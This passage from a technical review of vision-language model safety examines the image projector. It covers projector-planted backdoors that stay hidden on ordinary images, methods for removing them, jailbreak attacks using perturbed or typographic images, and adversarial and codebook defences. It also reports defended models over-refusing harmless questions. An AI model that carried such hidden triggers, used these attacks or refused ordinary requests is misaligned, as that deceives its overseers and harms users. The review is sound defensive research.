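Changes to the projector accounted for both a sharp drop in GLM-5.2's reasoning about images and a later increase. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the first stage of training, every example answer had an empty reasoning section, which taught the projector to produce image tokens that led to immediate answers. Afterwards the model almost never reasoned about images. When reinforcement learning began, the first four batches of 512 examples contained no reasoning, according to Baseten. One answer in the fifth batch did, and after that update the model reasoned more and more often.

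The Qwen3 models had a similar problem, to different degrees. The table shows results on MMMU-Pro with a prompt instruction that switches reasoning on.

| Qwen3 model | Answers with reasoning, before reinforcement learning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 19% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| 8 billion | 26% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| 14 billion | 81% | 44.5% | 45.3% |
| 32 billion | 62% | 44.4% | 43.4% |

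The two larger models usually followed the instruction despite the projector's training, while the two smaller ones usually did not. Reinforcement learning then helped the smaller models most. For the Qwen3 models, a quarter of the reward depended on writing some reasoning, so it is unsurprising that they started doing so again.

Lee and colleagues argue that when the language model is frozen, behaviours taught through the projector act like instructions in a prompt, and a stronger prompt can override them. They therefore consider any behavioural guarantee trained into the projector weak. The results for the larger Qwen3 models support this, since a short written instruction often overrode the taught behaviour. They did not test refusals, which may be harder to override because the language model's own training also favours them. But an attacker usually writes the text of the request, and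 so controls the instructions that compete with what the projector was trained to do.

Ordinary projector training can also have unintended effects. In this case, the developers chose short answers to make the image features easier to learn, but the model lost a major ability whenever an image was present. A similar choice could change how often a model refuses, and text-only tests would not reveal it.

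### How much depends on freezing the language model?

Similar results with 3D objects suggest that the projector's influence is not limited to photographs. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, connected an encoder for 3D shapes to three language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They compared training only the projector, which had 8 to 11 million weights, with also training the language model using LoRA. Each run had 16 hours on one chip. The models with only the projector trained usually named objects as well as the others or better, but they also trained on about twice as many examples in that time.

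Training both parts damaged the language model's other abilities. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on school maths problems fell from 87.0% to 0.6%. A drop that large may partly reflect poor training settings, since Iskandar and colleagues deliberately did little to tune them. The Qwen3.5 models lost much less, although the 9-billion-parameter version still fell from 83.6% to 67.8% on a test of following instructions. The team suggest, but do not test, that training a projector is like searching for the best possible prompt, which fits the view that its effects resemble those of instructions.

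Training the projector seems to matter much less when the language model is trained afterwards, as in LLaVA-1.5. Gröger and colleagues found that a fraction of the caption data is enough, and then skipped the first stage altogether. They calculated a projector from the average and the main directions of spread of the image vectors and of the word vectors, without pairing any caption with its image. After the usual second stage, models that started this way beat the standard ones in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of the standard models' score in the other four. The remaining weakness was mainly in reading text in images.

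A projector's effect therefore depends on when it is trained. If the language model is trained afterwards, it can adapt to many different projectors and might also adapt around a safety behaviour placed in one. If the projector is trained last, with the language model frozen, it determines the image tokens and the language model does not adapt to them afterwards.

### Safety and a hidden fault in the same projector

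*ProjLens* provides the most direct evidence about safety. It trained only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with everything else frozen, on data that an attacker had partly poisoned. The clean data taught the model to answer harmful requests safely, while the poisoned data planted a backdoor that made it give harmful answers to images with a visual trigger.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
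|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful prompts, no trigger | 25.0% | 99.2% |
| Planted harmful output, with trigger | 0% | 82.0% |
| POPE | 80.2% | 62.5% |
| MathVista | 24.3% | 17.7% |

The projector can therefore carry a safety behaviour and a hidden fault at the same time, as it did here. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary images would have seen a large gain in safety and no sign of the backdoor.

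The gain came with a large drop in accuracy. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture. Guessing scores about 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images. The study has no control trained on the same data without the poison, so the drop could come from the safety training, the backdoor or both. The study also planted three other faults, such as a caption for the wrong picture, using ordinary questions and captions as the clean data. With those faults, POPE scores stayed between 79.2% and 82.2%. This suggests that a backdoor need not reduce accuracy and that the safety data may have caused the drop, but the faults and the datasets both differed.

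The rise from 25% to 99% does not show that the safe behaviour extends to other kinds of request, because the test prompts came from the same benchmark as the training data. A model that refused everything would also score well, and the study did not measure over-refusal directly. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model with a simple two-layer projector.

The safe behaviour may also have been shallow. Even without the trigger, the average probability per word of the planted harmful answer rose from 17% to 72%. Part of this rise probably comes from the model learning the answer's wording, because the calculation supplies the earlier words at each step. But the rise is also consistent with training having moved the model closer to giving the harmful answer on all images, with the trigger then causing it to give that answer.

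### How the fault works

To see how the projector stored the fault, the *ProjLens* team compared its weights before and after training. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a layer, ΔW, into a sum of simple components. For an input vector x,

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each component measures how strongly x contains one pattern, vᵢ, and adds a proportional amount of one output direction, uᵢ. The sizes σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest. The change looked unremarkable by these sizes, as it was spread over many components. The team also found no individual neurons that responded only to the trigger.

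The change in the image tokens was much simpler. Training had shifted them mainly along one direction, which was nearly the same for every image, with or without the trigger. If hⱼ is the encoder's vector for patch j and d is the shared direction, the shift is roughly

Δzⱼ ≈ sⱼ d

The strength sⱼ varied from patch to patch and correlated above 0.95 with the length of hⱼ. The team suggests that the trigger changes the lengths of some encoder vectors, which alters how far those image tokens move, and that this difference causes the language model to produce the planted behaviour. For a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary questions, they converted the shared direction into words. The most frequent words included "I" and "m", which fits the opening of a refusal such as "I'm sorry". The projector had apparently learned to push image tokens towards the opening of the planted refusal.

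The evidence for the role of length is weaker than the correlation suggests. In any linear layer, doubling the input doubles the effect of a change in the weights, so longer vectors will tend to move further after almost any training. If the encoder's vectors have a large part in common, they should also move in a similar direction. An unpoisoned projector might therefore show both patterns. A better test would be to lengthen the vectors of an ordinary image and see whether the fault appears.

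### Removing the fault

If a few components hold the fault, removing them should repair the model. *ProjLens* removed the largest component of the change in the projector's first layer, and the rate of harmless answers, evidently measured with the trigger present, rose from 28.9% to 86.9%. Removing more components was less effective, with a rate of 76.0% after five. Undoing the whole change would restore the original projector, which gave harmless answers only 25% of the time, so the remaining components probably held much of the safety training. Removing up to five components of the change in the second layer raised the rate to 53.3% at most.

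The repair worked better for some faults than for others. With a backdoor that added a phrase to captions, removing components from the first layer raised the caption score only from 0.37 to 0.42, and removing them from the second layer lowered it. The model had scored 0.92 on images without the trigger.

A later study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, makes the comparison with clean training that *ProjLens* lacks. They planted six kinds of backdoor in the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the corresponding modules of Qwen3-VL-8B, then compared the main directions of each weight change with those from clean training. The sizes of the components were nearly identical, which explains why the change in *ProjLens* looked ordinary. Most directions also matched to within 30 degrees, but a few differed by more than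 70 degrees, and these were essential to the backdoors.

Their repair, OrthoPurify, needs the original weights and a small set of clean examples. The defender briefly trains the original projector on the clean examples to get a reference, and finds the directions in the suspect weight change that differ from it by more than 50 degrees. If the columns of D are these directions, the repaired weights are

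W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

With 64 clean examples, this reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 24 combinations of model, task and backdoor, where it had been between 82% and 100%. Performance on clean images mostly stayed about the same or improved, although in one case accuracy fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. Ordinary training on 1,000 clean examples was much less reliable. On LLaVA's captioning task, it left five of the six backdoors with success rates above 83%.

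The result depended on which directions were removed. On the same captioning task, removing the same number of random directions left average success rates of 37 to 71%, depending on the backdoor. Removing the directions most like clean training failed to eliminate four of the six backdoors and made the captions worse. The harmful directions accounted for only 3 to 15% of the weight change, measured by the sum of its squares. Removing the largest components, as in *ProjLens*, may therefore miss the backdoor or remove useful learning too.

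Yang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that kept the backdoor's weight change close to the clean directions. OrthoPurify still removed the backdoor, but the defender lowered the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees for this test. In all these experiments the backdoor produced a fixed, harmless phrase, so they do not show that the method would remove a backdoor that produces varied harmful answers.

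OrthoPurify could also remove a safety behaviour. It treats any main direction missing from the reference as suspect, and a reference trained only on captions would have no safety training. The team checked that the repair did little harm to clean models trained on captions and questions, but they did not test it on a projector trained to refuse. A defender would probably need to include safety examples when training the reference.

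## Does adversarial training of the projector stop image attacks?

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images so that it learns to resist them. Lu and colleagues adversarially trained the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and reported large drops in attack success, but the attacks in their projector-only test contained no perturbed images. A later study found that adversarial training of the projector and language model failed when the vision encoder was ordinary CLIP.

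### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L over a set of examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that do well on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the desired output for image x, δ is the pixel change and ε is its limit, as before. The inner maximisation represents the attacker and the outer minimisation represents the defender.

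The inner problem has no exact solution for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name has nothing to do with the projector.) Each step moves every pixel by a small amount a in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts off any change larger than ε:

δ ← clip(δ + a · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The defence is only as good as this inner attack. If PGD finds weak perturbations, the model learns to resist only weak perturbations.

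### How ProEAT works

Lu and colleagues published their method in March 2025 as ProEAT and later renamed it E²AT, short for "efficient end-to-end adversarial training". The figures below come from the ProEAT version.

The projector step works on image tokens alone. Let F(x) = P(E(x)) be the tokens for image x. The inner loop looks for the change δ that moves the tokens furthest, measured by the average squared difference between F(x + δ) and F(x). It has to start from a small random change, because at δ = 0 the two are identical and the gradient is zero. The outer step then adjusts the projector's weights to undo the movement:

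L_projector = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖²

This training doesn't use the question, the answer or the language model, so the projector learns nothing about harm. It learns to produce the same tokens for a noisy picture as for the clean one, whether the picture shows a cat or a bomb.

The published equation alone allows a useless solution, because a projector that turned every image into the same tokens would have a loss of zero. Training also needs something to keep the clean tokens informative, such as a fixed copy of the original tokens or a second loss on ordinary questions, and the equation includes neither.

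The full system does have such a second loss, but it also trains the language model. The perturbed images now aim at a chosen harmful answer, and a text attack called GCG adds a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. Lu and colleagues took 520 harmful questions from AdvBench, a standard set, and paired them with perturbed photographs. The model learns to refuse these while it continues to train on ordinary examples:

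L_joint = −log P(refusal | perturbed image, attacked text) − log P(y | clean image, clean text)

The system weights each loss term by its share of the recent total loss, so the goal the model is doing worse on gets more weight. Another term limits drift by comparing the model's losses with those of a reference model. The main results, including the near-zero success of most text attacks, are for this full system, not the projector alone.

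### The result for the projector alone

Lu and colleagues tested the projector step separately on LLaVA. The table gives attack success rates for typographic images (FigStep) and for query-relevant images, which show something related to the harmful request. It also gives accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions about images.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | Query-relevant images | Accuracy |
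|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36% | 32% | 55% |
| Hardened encoder (Robust CLIP) | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| Adversarially trained projector | 4% | 16% | 53% |
| Full system, with language model | 18% | 0% | 58% |

They conclude that adversarial training helps more at the projector than at the encoder. In these results it does, and it also reduces accuracy less. But neither attack uses optimised pixel noise. FigStep prints a sentence on a plain background, and the query-relevant attack uses generated pictures. The projector was trained to resist one kind of attack and tested on two others. The hardened encoder, built to withstand perturbed images, was also tested only on these other attacks, so the comparison provides little evidence about which module is the better place to stop perturbed images.

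The last row is odd too, because FigStep succeeds more than four times as often against the full system as against the version with only the projector trained. The full system adds safety training for the language model, which should help against typographic images, or at least do no harm.

### Figures that do not agree

Some of this may come from inconsistencies in the paper. Lu and colleagues also varied the largest pixel change used in training:

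| Limit ε | FigStep | Query-relevant images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 23% | 25% | 52.9% |
| 8/255 | 4% | 16% | 57.7% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 14% | 52.4% |

The paper recommends a perturbation size (ε) of 8/255 because it combines low attack success with the highest accuracy. However, that row seems to mix two models, since its attack figures match the projector-only model and its accuracy matches the full system. If the other rows describe projector-only training, accuracy at 8/255 should be about 53%. Accuracy would then hardly depend on ε, and the largest perturbations would look best.

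The full system also has two conflicting sets of results. In the main comparison, FigStep attacks succeed 18% of the time and query-relevant images never do. In a comparison of training attacks, what appears to be the same system, with the same 57.7% accuracy, has rates of 7% for FigStep and 27% for query-relevant images. Depending on which table is right, the full system either eliminates query-relevant attacks or barely reduces them from the undefended model's 32%.

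The test that should isolate the projector's contribution is an ablation, in which the researchers remove one part of the method and train again. They ran it on Bunny-4B, a smaller model, with one pass through the data:

| Training of Bunny-4B | FigStep | Query-relevant images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42% | 15% | 55.4% |
| Without projector step | 32% | 5% | 53.3% |
| Without adjustable loss weights | 5% | 5% | 52.3% |
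| 20 image steps, 10 text steps | 23% | 2% | 54.7% |
| 10 image steps, 50 text steps | 0% | 2% | 48.6% |
| 10 image steps, no text steps | 14% | 0% | 51.3% |
| No image steps, 10 text steps | 14% | 14% | 49.6% |

The "steps" are rounds of the inner attack on each input. Leaving out the projector stage raised FigStep's success rate from 23% in the 20-step version to 32%, which suggests that the stage helps modestly. But the rate ranged from 0% to 23% under other changes to the recipe, so a nine-point difference between single training runs is not strong evidence.

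In the bottom row, where training used no image perturbation, FigStep succeeded 14% of the time, less often than after training with 20 image steps. Training on pixel noise therefore does not seem to be what protects Bunny from typographic images. The results for query-relevant attacks are more consistent with image training helping, since their success stayed at 14% without image steps and fell to 2% or less with them.

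### Why would training on noise help against written text?

Perhaps the defended model can no longer read the text. A network that learns to ignore small pixel changes may also learn to ignore thin strokes. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put several adversarially trained encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The model scored 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 31.0% with the Robust CLIP encoder, 24.9% with the SimCLIP encoder, and 9.8% with a smaller encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet photographs.

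If hardening the projector has the same effect, a typographic attack fails because the language model never receives the written request, and its irrelevant answer counts as safe. At the largest ε, FigStep's success fell to 0%, while success with query-relevant images, which depend less on letters, fell only to 14%. These results fit that explanation, and a small drop on LLaVA-Bench would not rule it out, because general questions about a picture often require no reading.

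There is also evidence against it. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, FigStep succeeded almost as often on LLaVA with the hardened encoder as before (34%), though on mPLUG-Owl2 its success rate fell from 32% to 4%. FigStep's letters are also large, and a model may still read them even when it can no longer read the small print on a shop sign. Asking the defended model to copy out the text in each FigStep image would quickly settle the question.

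Over-refusal is another possible explanation. The projector loss contains no refusals, so it cannot teach over-refusal directly, but retraining might still shift the image tokens in a way that happens to make the model stricter, as a blank image sometimes does. The evidence for over-refusal is stronger in the full system. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA to refuse with one fixed sentence, both image attacks failed every time, but accuracy fell to 50.5% and the model refused legitimate questions. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, accuracy recovered to 57.7% but FigStep's success rate rose to 18%, so some of the protection evidently disappeared along with the over-refusal.

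The training data may encourage this. The joint loss pairs perturbed images with harmful questions and clean images with harmless ones, so a model can do well by refusing whenever a picture looks unnatural, whatever the request. A page of printed words also looks unnatural next to ordinary photographs. Adding perturbed images with harmless questions and ordinary answers would remove the shortcut.

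A demonstration with a robot arm leaves the same doubt. Lu and colleagues commanded the arm to put a bomb in a marked zone, a knife on a teddy bear and a used battery in an empty cup. The undefended model attempted all three tasks. The defended model attempted none, and its replies stated each time that it could not work out or report where the objects were. It may have been refusing, or it may have become worse at locating objects. The demonstration cannot separate the two because all three commands were meant to be harmful.

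### The limit set by a frozen encoder

Even with perfect training, a projector behind a frozen encoder faces a limit that follows from a short calculation. When an attacker changes x to x + δ, the encoder's output moves from h = E(x) to h′ = E(x + δ). Training the projector changes neither. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves by more than K times the movement of its input, so

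‖P(h′) − P(h)‖ ≤ K · ‖h′ − h‖

For LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projector, K is at most 1.13 · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a weight matrix W can stretch a vector and 1.13 is roughly the steepest slope of GELU. The defender can't control the second factor in the bound, ‖h′ − h‖, so to guarantee stable image tokens they have to make the projector stretch less, at least in the directions in which an attacker can push the encoder's output.

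Halving all the weights in W₂ would halve the effect of an attack, but it would also halve the difference between the tokens for a cat and those for a dog, so shrinking the weights uniformly does not help. A defence has to reduce how far an attack moves the tokens relative to the distance between the tokens for images that really differ.

So the projector has to be selective. Near any point h it behaves almost linearly, and a small movement Δh shifts the image tokens by about J Δh, where the matrix J stretches some directions more than others. Training can flatten a direction, reducing its stretch to almost nothing. This blocks attacks along that direction, but it also removes any ordinary information that the encoder expresses there. Flattening does no harm if attackers use directions that natural images leave empty, but if they use the directions that distinguish one letter from another,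 the model loses its ability to read text in images.

In the worst case no projector can help. Let x′ be a different image whose tokens lie a distance D from those of x. Suppose the attacker can change x so that the encoder's output comes within η of E(x′), and suppose the defended projector holds the movement of x's tokens under attack to at most r. Going from x's tokens to those of x′ by way of the perturbed image gives

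D ≤ r + Kη, and therefore r ≥ D − Kη

As η approaches zero, r must be at least D. Either the attack can turn the tokens of x into those of x′, or the projector already gave both images the same tokens. The encoder has already lost the difference, so no later module that receives only its output can restore it.

Malik and colleagues tried to make LLaVA give each of three false captions for each of 25 photographs, using 10,000 steps of optimisation. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the success rate was close to 100%. This shows that attackers can control the description almost at will, but not that the encoder's output ever matches its output for a real picture of the thing described.

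If the encoder's output for an attacked image does not match that of any natural image, the projector may be able to correct it. Malik and colleagues compared image tokens from clean and perturbed versions of the same pictures and found an average cosine similarity of 0.53. Adding random noise to the perturbed pictures raised it to 0.71. They infer that the attack pushes the encoder's output into an unstable region that natural images do not occupy, and that noise moves it part of the way back. A projector could learn to correct outputs in that region without degrading its handling of natural images. However, LLaVA's projector handles each patch separately, so it would have to recognise a tampered vector without comparing it with its neighbours. An attacker who knew about the defence would also look for perturbations whose vectors appear natural.

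### Hardening the encoder instead

Training the encoder reduces ‖h′ − h‖ itself. Robust CLIP did this in 2024 with a method called FARE, which adjusts the encoder E so that perturbed images give nearly the same output as clean images do in the original encoder E₀:

min over E of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² ]

This loss is much like ProEAT's projector loss, but it applies to the vision encoder, one module earlier. The important difference is the fixed target E₀(x), which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same features. SimCLIP, from the same year, also keeps its features close to CLIP's, so a developer can put either encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

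Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness to CLIP also limits how robust the encoder can become. They prefer to train LLaVA around encoders that other researchers trained from the start on perturbed images, using very large collections of images with text. The 2025 project Robust-LLaVA took the same approach. In the table, caption scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, and question scores are accuracy in percent. All attacks change pixels by at most 8/255. The strong attack tries several target captions or answers per image, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

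| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, strong attack | Questions, clean | Questions, strong attack | Reading text, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| SimCLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 |
| Trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
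| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as the CLIP encoder, keeps more than three times as much captioning ability under the strong attack as FARE and loses only about four points in reading text. So with enough data, an encoder can apparently learn to be robust without losing much fine detail. A small projector working from CLIP's finished features may be unable to do this.

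The same study contains the most damaging result for a projector defence. Malik and colleagues froze LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder and trained the projector and language model on perturbed images in the second training stage. On clean images, caption scores fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strong attack, both were zero. They cite another team that also found that such training fails with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

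Even with the language model's help, the projector gave no protection here. That is what one would expect if the encoder's output has already moved too far. But the experiment is not quite a test of ProEAT, because it used a different training loss and only three steps of inner attack at a limit of 4/255, and it measured the quality of captions and answers, not refusals. A model that describes a perturbed image wrongly may still refuse a harmful request that comes with it. The poor scores on clean images also suggest that the training itself went badly, and gentler training might do less damage.

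Behind AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training did help. Under the strong attack, caption scores rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the corresponding scores on clean images fell by 4.0 and 2.5 points. Extending the training to the projector-only first stage made little further difference, with captions falling to 42.0 and questions rising to 30.7%. Letting the encoder change during second-stage adversarial training made results worse, with captions at 35.1, presumably because it overwrote some of the encoder's existing robustness.

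A projector can at least preserve robustness that the encoder provides. In a preliminary test, Malik and colleagues fitted a single linear layer, without adversarial training, from each hardened encoder to CLIP's feature space. They then attacked the result with small perturbations (1/255). Encoders trained at large scale on images and text kept much of their ability to classify pictures, while those trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

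Better encoders also help against jailbreaks that use perturbed images. Malik and colleagues report that their models, trained without any jailbreak examples, produced much less toxic text under white-box attacks of this kind at every strength tested. The benefit can be small on a wider mix of jailbreaks, as Yang and colleagues found with SimCLIP.

*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) notes that hardening an encoder often requires retraining all of it or obtaining labelled data. Hardening therefore does not suit systems designed to keep the encoder frozen. It can also make a model report objects that are not in the image. On POPE, LLaVA's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) fell from 86.4 with CLIP to 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L, 77.1 with FARE and 74.3 with SimCLIP.

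### How strong were the attacks?

Lu and colleagues also tested ProEAT against attackers who know the defence. Successful attempts out of 100 fell from 68 to 2 for BAP, which alters both image and text. They fell from 98 to 8 for GCG and from 100 to 8 for AutoDAN, which both change only the text.

These large reductions are weak evidence about the projector. All three tests used the full system, so the language model's new refusals may account for most of the gain. Only BAP perturbs the image, and the model was trained against GCG. All three attacks are existing methods, and Lu and colleagues don't describe adapting them to exploit this defence. BAP succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts, so its true success rate could be as high as 7%.

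Measured robustness can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. In the table above, FARE's caption score is 39.0 under the single attack and 13.0 under the strong one, with the same limit on pixel changes, so testing with only the single attack would have made the encoder look three times as robust as it was. Malik and colleagues also tried random noise as a defence for ordinary CLIP. It made CLIP nearly as robust as the hardened models, even when the attacker planned for noise in general, but they say the protection does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attacks.

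Good results on FigStep cannot replace such tests. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes a defence whose results on FigStep contrasted with its results on another attack, and calls for methods that still work when the attacker has the model's weights. The paper's own method, SafeMLLM, alternates between attack and defence steps. The attack step optimises blocks of noise while the model's weights stay fixed.

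A fair test of the projector alone would freeze the retrained module and give the attacker its weights. The attacker would then use many steps and several random starts to search for pixel changes that move the image tokens towards those of a chosen picture, or that push the model directly towards a harmful answer. The test should also include changes larger than 8/255. That limit makes sense when an attacker has to hide the noise from someone else who will look at the image, but a user jailbreaking a model with their own picture doesn't need to hide it.

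## Can the projector filter out harmful images?

Lu and colleagues trained the projector to keep its image tokens steady, whatever the picture showed. Another approach is to classify the picture and refuse if it is harmful. Q-MLLM, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, does this. It also limits image tokens to a fixed vocabulary, which is meant to stop perturbed images. The harm filter works fairly well on ordinary pictures, but the evidence that a fixed vocabulary stops a capable attacker is much weaker.

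### An early safety projector

Adding a harm classifier beside the projector goes back at least to Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*. They kept LLaVA-1.5's projector unchanged and added three modules. A "safety projector" turns the encoder's vectors into features that carry information about risk. Safety tokens are trainable vectors that accompany the image tokens. A safety head combines the safety features with the user's text and predicts one of six types of risk and one of three levels. The system then adds safety information to the prompt based on this prediction.

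Training these modules took about an hour on four chips. GPT-4 graded the 7B model's answers to RTVLM, a set of difficult image questions, and the average score rose from 6.39 to 8.18 out of 10. Training the language model as well raised it only to 8.26. On pornographic images the score rose from 1.19 to 7.49. But the team trained on 80% of RTVLM and tested on the other 20%, so the gain on unfamiliar material may be smaller.

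The safety head produced most of the improvement in safety. In an ablation on pornographic images, the model scored 1.51 without the head or the tokens, 1.61 with only the tokens and 7.64 with only the head. The modules also made the model too cautious. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound risky, it answered 76.9% of the harmless questions, down from 91.2%.

In *PSA-VLM*, a largely overlapping team (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) later presented the same modules as a "concept bottleneck", a layer of readable labels that people can inspect and override. They extended the method to a 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 8.40 on RTVLM. They also acknowledge that the system sometimes refuses harmless images. The system's score on MMBench, an ordinary benchmark, rose from 68.5 to 71.9 when they excluded the pictures it flagged as unsafe. If every refusal counted as a wrong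 answer, the system refused about 5% of the questions.

### Replacing image tokens with codebook entries

Q-MLLM follows the design of LLaVA-1.5 but adds vector quantisation after the projector. A vector quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. For image patches, the codebook has 16,000 entries. If hⱼ is the projected vector for patch j and e₁, e₂, … are the entries, the language model receives

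h̃ⱼ = e_k, where k = argminᵢ ‖hⱼ − eᵢ‖²

The formula selects the entry with the smallest squared distance from hⱼ. Image tokens then come from a fixed vocabulary, as text tokens do.

A codebook with two entries in two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows the effect:

| Projected point | Squared distance to (1, 0) | Squared distance to (0, 1) | Entry chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.05 | 1.45 | (1, 0) |
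| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.85 | (1, 0) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.32 | (0, 1) |

An attacker who moves the point from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.4) achieves nothing, because the language model still receives (1, 0). Moving it to (0.4, 0.6) changes the entry the model receives. The boundary between the two cells is the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal.

Quantisation removes small movements within a cell but magnifies those that cross a boundary. Moving from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) is a step of 0.03, but the output jumps by 1.41, about 50 times as far. A quantiser therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Whether quantisation makes image tokens more stable depends on whether typical patches lie farther from a boundary than an attacker can push them. Zhao and colleagues do not report either distance.

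The harm filter uses a second codebook. The encoder produces a summary vector for the whole image, which LLaVA normally discards. Here, that vector also passes through the projector, and the quantiser assigns it to one of the codebook's 128 entries. The developers mark some of these entries as harmful. If the quantiser assigns an image's vector to a marked entry, the system refuses the request without running the language model.

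### What trains when

In the first stage, the encoder and language model are frozen, and training adjusts the projector and both codebooks on LLaVA's captioned images. The total loss combines four goals:

- The codebook loss moves the chosen entries towards the projector's outputs.
- The commitment loss moves the projector's outputs towards the chosen entries.
- The semantic loss moves the quantised summary vector towards the language model's final-layer representation of the caption, so that the 128 entries reflect what pictures are about.
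- The generative loss is the usual one for predicting the caption.

In the second stage, Q-MLLM freezes the projector and codebooks and trains the language model on LLaVA's conversation data, so the language model learns to work with the codebooks. The defence therefore changes both the projector and the language model.

Marking the harmful entries requires no further training. The team ran 50 images from each of seven harmful categories and 500 neutral images through the finished model. They marked an entry as harmful if more than 60% of the images assigned to it came from a single harmful category. For example, an entry with 14 pictures of guns and 6 neutral pictures would count as harmful, because 70% are guns.

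The choice of calibration images and threshold made little difference, because most of the harmful categories fell mainly into one or two entries. Across five random sets of images and thresholds from 40% to 80%, average detection stayed between 75.7% and 76.7%, and false positives between 3.0% and 3.8%.

### Results on jailbreaks

The table gives defence success rates in percent. ImgJP and VAA are attacks that use perturbed images. ETA, which checks the image and then the answer, is the best of the competing defences on average.

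| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | ETA | Q-MLLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, pixel changes up to 8/255 | 58.5 | 96.1 | 100 |
| ImgJP, up to 16/255 | 54.4 | 95.6 | 100 |
| ImgJP, unlimited | 26.2 | 94.6 | 100 |
| VAA, unlimited | 50.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| FigStep | 43.0 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8 | 84.1 | 96.5 |
| Average | 49.5 | 92.1 | 98.4 |

ImgJP makes up half of the average. The VAA test had only 40 requests, and Q-MLLM failed on one, a request it also answered without an image. The team attributed the failure to the language model and corrected it by editing that model's weights.

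The results on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench need another explanation, because these attacks use no optimised noise for the quantiser to remove. Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantisation degrades the harmful content in the picture. But on MM-Vet, a benchmark of several visual skills, the score for reading text fell only from 21.2 to 19.4. This drop seems too small to mean that the model can no longer read FigStep's large letters.

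The language model may explain part of the gain. With no image, Q-MLLM-7B had a perfect score on the harmful questions from both sets, but the paper gives no equivalent figures for LLaVA-1.5. It also calls the base model "Llama2-7B" while citing the source for Vicuna, so it is unclear whether the two systems started from the same language model. The paper does not test the jailbreaks with the filter or the patch codebook switched off, which would show what each contributes. It does not measure over-refusal either.

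### How good is the harm filter?

The team compared Q-MLLM with five detectors attached to LLaVA-1.5, using harmful images paired with an innocent request to describe them. SafeCLIP, the team's earlier method, compares the encoder's summary vector with descriptions of harmful content. LlavaGuard is a separate model that checks the image. ECSO has the vision-language model check its own answer, MLLM-Protector has another model check the answer, and ETA checks both the image and the answer. All figures are percentages.

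| System | Harmful images, defence success | Neutral images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| LlavaGuard | 49.1 | 3.4 |
| ECSO | 52.8 | 10.7 |
| MLLM-Protector | 53.3 | 2.3 |
| ETA | 54.7 | 4.6 |
| SafeCLIP | 66.8 | 3.2 |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 75.9 | 3.6 |

Q-MLLM did best on average, but not in every category. It caught 92.3% of pornographic images and 83.1% of knives, but only 65.3% of bloody scenes and 62.9% of insulting gestures. SafeCLIP was better on bloody scenes (67.9%), and LlavaGuard was better on insulting gestures (73.5%). Q-MLLM took an average of 1.18 seconds to answer, only slightly longer than LLaVA-1.5 (1.13 seconds).

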